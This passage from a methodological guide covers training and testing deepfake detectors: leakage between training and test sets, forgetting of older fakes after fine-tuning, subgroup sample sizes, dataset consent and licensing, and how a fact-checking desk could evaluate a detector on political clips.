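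The gains probably overstate how much the training would help on a new collection, because the test clips came from the same year and website as the training clips and were labelled by the same people. Chandra and colleagues removed duplicates but don't describe keeping the same person or account from appearing in both the training and test sets. They also cut the audio into four-second pieces without saying whether they divided the recordings between the sets first. If they didn't, pieces of one recording could be in both sets.

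Poor results after fine-tuning can come from the training settings as well as from too little data. Chandra and colleagues blame the small number of images for their weak image results, but Castaneda and colleagues got a much better result from the same share of the images by improving the training settings. A developer should try several settings before giving up on a small dataset.

### Laboratory fakes processed to look posted

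Processing laboratory clips takes little work and keeps their exact labels. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* reports that adding its simulated overlays to the training data raised accuracy on posted clips by around 5%, presumably percentage points. Training on all of DeepFake-MIX, which also includes clips from newer generators, raised accuracy across datasets by about 10%. The paper doesn't break down the overlay gain by detector or type of overlay.

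Imitating a platform's compression has better support. Montibeller and colleagues fine-tuned each detector on only 280 clips, half real and half fake, and in most tests clips with imitated compression worked about as well as clips that had actually been uploaded. The evidence for sound is less encouraging. In the Fake Speech Wild experiments, adding artificial noise and music helped only when the training data also included some speech posted on social media.

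The three kinds of data work best together. A sensible order is to train first on varied laboratory clips, then apply the same overlays and compression to real and fake clips, and finally add posted clips. Pooling all the data would leave the posted clips with little influence. If a developer adds 1,220 posted clips to 100,000 laboratory clips and trains on random batches of 64, the average batch contains less than one posted clip. Drawing perhaps a quarter of each batch from the posted set would fix this, but the detector would then see those clips many times and could memorise them. A separate validation set shows when that starts to happen.

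### Losing the ability to detect older fakes

Fine-tuning a detector only on new data can ruin its performance on old data. Barrington and colleagues fine-tuned two published versions of GenConViT on DeepSpeak. They report that F1 scores were above 0.9 on DeepSpeak but fell from about 0.7 to below 0.2 on Celeb-DF v2, the original dataset.

After fine-tuning, both versions of GenConViT caught nearly all the fakes in Celeb-DF but also flagged more than 90% of its real clips as fake. Their F1 scores were low because the calculation evidently treats "real" as the positive class. The accuracies for the lip-sync detector LipFD fit its F1 scores only if "fake" is the positive class, so the two detectors' F1 scores aren't comparable. LipFD kept an F1 of about 0.7 on both datasets by labeling almost everything fake, including 72% of DeepSpeak's real clips.

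Barrington and colleagues don't report AUC for GenConViT, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of its collapse. But *SynthForensics* (2026) also found a loss in AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It fine-tuned nine face detectors on new synthetic videos, and nearly all reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.99 on similar videos. On the older FaceForensics++, the two detectors that had gained the most from the new data, AltFreezing and FTCN, fell to 0.655 and 0.571. Detectors that examine single frames kept 84% to 99% of their earlier performance.

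The obvious precaution when fine-tuning is to keep old clips in the training data. Adjusting only a small part of the network can also limit overfitting, but the detector may then learn too little. GenD, which adjusts 0.03% of its parameters, was the only one of the nine detectors that got slightly worse on the new videos. Developers using either method should test on the old data before and after fine-tuning.

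### Keeping the test set separate

A test measures performance on unfamiliar videos only if the training data has nothing in common with them that could give away the answer.

| What the two sets might share | What the detector could learn | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| People | A familiar face or voice | Put all of a person's clips in one set, counting both people in a face swap |
| Source clips | The room, movements or sentence | Keep each real clip with every fake made from it |
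| Generators | One tool's mistakes | Leave out every fake from some tools, including combinations with other tools |
| Accounts | A logo, editing style or regular voice | Put all of an account's posts in one set |
| Dates | Copies of a post or clips about one event | Test only on posts that first appeared after a cut-off date |

Researchers can separate people, sources and accounts at the same time by linking any two clips that share one of them and treating all connected clips as a group. Each group goes entirely into training, validation or testing. For example, if one clip puts a senator's face on an actor and another clip from the same account shows a mayor, all clips of the senator, the actor and the mayor belong to one group.

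Political collections may be impossible to split so that no person appears in both the training and test data, because a president who appears with many other people can link most of the clips. It is then better to split by date and account, and to report separate scores for people who do and don't appear in the training data. Each clip should be dated by its earliest known copy, so that a repost of an old fake isn't counted as new.

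Copies are easy to miss after a platform has resized or cropped them. Perceptual hashing helps by giving each frame a short fingerprint that changes little when the picture is compressed. Miyachi and Uys used it to look for copies of several face-video benchmarks in BitMind's training data and scored their detector without the matches. Including the matches changed the AUC by at most 0.017. The method doesn't detect different clips of the same person, and Miyachi and Uys acknowledge that celebrities appear in both their training and test data.

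Clips from generators left out of training should also be scored separately. The MAVOS-DD test for unfamiliar generators includes the entire ordinary test set, so a quarter of its 28,412 fakes come from generators used in training. The detector AVFF had an AUC of 0.94 on this mixture. For two generators that were not in the training data, its AUC was 0.99 on Sonic, a talking-head generator, but only 0.78 on Roop, a face-swap program.

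The validation set needs the same care, because developers use it to choose settings and thresholds. GenD's developers found that the validation clips in FaceForensics++ were so similar to its training clips that every version of their detector quickly scored well, so they replaced the validation clips with clips from other datasets.

### Reporting by content feature and choosing a sample size

A detector's overall score depends on how common features such as music are in the test set. Suppose a detector is 85% accurate on clips without music and 60% accurate on clips with it. Its overall accuracy would be 80% if a fifth of the clips had music and 70% if three fifths did. Publishing both subgroup scores lets readers estimate the accuracy for their own mix of videos.

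The most useful features to report are captions over the face, cuts, the number of faces, off-screen speech, music, language, platform and which track is fake. Each subgroup has to be large enough to give a meaningful score. For an expected accuracy p and a margin of error e, the number of clips needed for a 95% interval is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

With p = 0.75 and e = 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0025, or about 288 clips.

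| Clips in the subgroup | Margin at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.0 points |
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 288 | ±5.0 points |
| 814 | ±3.0 points |

The 814 test videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are enough to measure overall accuracy fairly precisely. But if a feature appears in a tenth of them, accuracy on that subgroup has a margin of error of more than nine percentage points. For two separate subgroups of 288 clips each, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about seven points.

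Recall depends only on the fakes and the false alarm rate only on the real clips, so measuring both this precisely could take 288 of each. More are needed when clips are similar. If each account supplied four clips and the similarity ρ in the earlier formula for effective sample size was 0.2, the requirement would rise to about 460 of each.

Most researchers won't have that many clips for every feature. They can choose three or four features in advance, collect extra clips that have them, and give only error counts for the rest. If they add clips this way, they should weight the overall score to match the mix of clips on the platform.

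### Consent, copyright and access

DeepSpeak has the clearest permission from the people it shows, because its paid participants agreed to appear in a public dataset. Barrington and colleagues criticise datasets that scrape footage first and consider consent later, and they won't knowingly license DeepSpeak for developing deepfake generators.

FakeAVCeleb, LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M use interviews with celebrities who never agreed to have their faces or voices altered. MAVOS-DD also uses YouTube footage without individual consent. Croitoru and colleagues, who built it, checked that the channels didn't explicitly forbid AI training, and they rely on a 2019 EU directive that permits some copying for research. They limit the dataset to non-commercial use, require users to fill in a form, and remove people from it on request.

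TrueMedia.org had permission from the people who submitted clips. Under its terms, "anything you share will not be private", and the organisation and its partners could use it. But a person who submits a suspicious video usually neither appears in it nor owns the copyright, so the terms couldn't provide consent from the person in the video.

Chandra and colleagues released the dataset under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, but they tell users to check whether such use is legal. Applicants for access must accept terms of use, give a work or university email address and link to evidence of relevant work.

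Even when a copyright exception covers scraped video, platforms have their own rules on automated downloading, and privacy law may apply to recognisable faces. A newsroom may not qualify for an exception written for research organisations, so it should get legal advice before sharing a collection.

Publishing only links to posts avoids distributing the media, but the dataset shrinks as posts disappear. Keeping the files under controlled access is better for repeating a test, although people must still be able to have their videos removed, which changes the test set. Researchers can deal with this by numbering each version and keeping every detector's score for every clip. When a clip is removed, they can recalculate all the old results without rerunning the detectors.

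### How a test set ages

A test set becomes less representative as new generators appear, platforms change their processing and developers train on its clips. Chandra and colleagues plan to open their dataset in May 2027 to anyone who accepts their terms, because they expect generators to be far more advanced by then than those used for its 2024 fakes.

The change can be large within a year, as the fall in recall between the two versions of DeepSpeak showed. Miyachi and Uys tested three dated versions of BitMind's video detector on one set of recent clips. The AUC rose from 0.864 for the November 2025 version to 0.904 for January 2026 and 0.936 for April 2026. The later versions had trained on fakes from the same families of generators, and their design may also have changed, so newer data may not explain the whole gain.

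In another test, the April version caught 80.0% of 17,039 fakes made between late June and early July 2026, with little change from week to week. Three weeks is too short to show how quickly the detector becomes outdated, and the collection has no real videos, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

Adding new clips once or twice a year seems reasonable, and it is what the makers of DeepSpeak plan to do. To keep results comparable, they or anyone else maintaining a benchmark can:

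1. Freeze each release and give it a date and version number.
2. Publish new clips as a separate part, collected and labelled by the same rules.
3. Run at least one unchanged older detector on every new part.
4. Run new detectors on the old parts too, and report each part separately.
5. Keep some clips private, so that developers can't train on them.

Suppose an old detector has an AUC of 0.80 on the 2026 clips and 0.74 on the 2027 clips, and a new detector has 0.83 on the 2027 clips. The newer clips are harder, and the new detector is better by 0.09 on them. Comparing its 2027 score with the old detector's 2026 score would show an improvement of only 0.03.

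### A worked choice for a fact-checking desk

A fact-checking desk that wants to test a detector on political clips of under a minute should start by testing existing products on its own clips, since training a detector may not be worth the cost. BitMind's video detector, which was not deliberately trained on Deepfake-Eval-2024, did as well on it as GenConViT did after fine-tuning.

If the desk does train a detector, it could start with both current parts of DeepSpeak for face swaps, lip-sync fakes and avatars. FakeAVCeleb adds cloned voices over genuine footage, which DeepSpeak lacks, and AV-Deepfake1M++ adds clips with only a few altered words. MAVOS-DD would add more languages if its non-commercial licence covers the desk's use. After checking these datasets for shortcuts, the desk should add captions, cuts, music and platform compression to both real and fake clips. It can then mix in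 the training part of Deepfake-Eval-2024 and keep the other 40% to compare its results with published scores.

The main test should come from the desk's own work. It should save every political clip that readers and reporters send in, including those that turn out to be ordinary, as soon as they arrive. Clips that became published fact-checks would be a biased sample, because editors choose them for their news value. For each clip, the desk should record:

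- the platform, account, language and date of the earliest known copy
- which people appear, and whether they are in the training data
- captions over the face, cuts, extra faces, off-screen speech and music
- whether the picture, the sound or both are fake, and in which seconds
- how the desk reached its verdict, such as by finding the original.

These labels should not depend on the detector's output. Clips that the desk can't resolve should stay in the collection as "unknown", because a later fact-check may settle them.

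Suppose the desk confirms 12 clips as fake and 12 as real each week. It could use clips from the first six weeks to set the threshold and clips from the next 24 weeks for testing, which would give 288 of each. If it needs an answer sooner, eight weeks of testing would give 96 of each, and a recall of 75% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

The report should give recall and the false alarm rate at the threshold chosen beforehand, with margins of error that allow for people and accounts that appear more than once. It should also give AUC, scores for the main content features, and separate results for clips whose originals the desk found. At least one version of the results should count a clip as a failure if the detector returns no answer for it. Monthly figures would show whether performance is declining, though each month's margin of error would be wide.

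The desk also needs to know how many of the clips a detector passes are fake. Fine-tuned GenConViT caught 65% of fakes and flagged 17% of real clips. At those rates, if half of 100 submitted clips were fake, the detector would pass about 59, of which 17 or 18 would be fake. The desk could use such a detector to decide which clips to check first, but not to clear a clip for publication.
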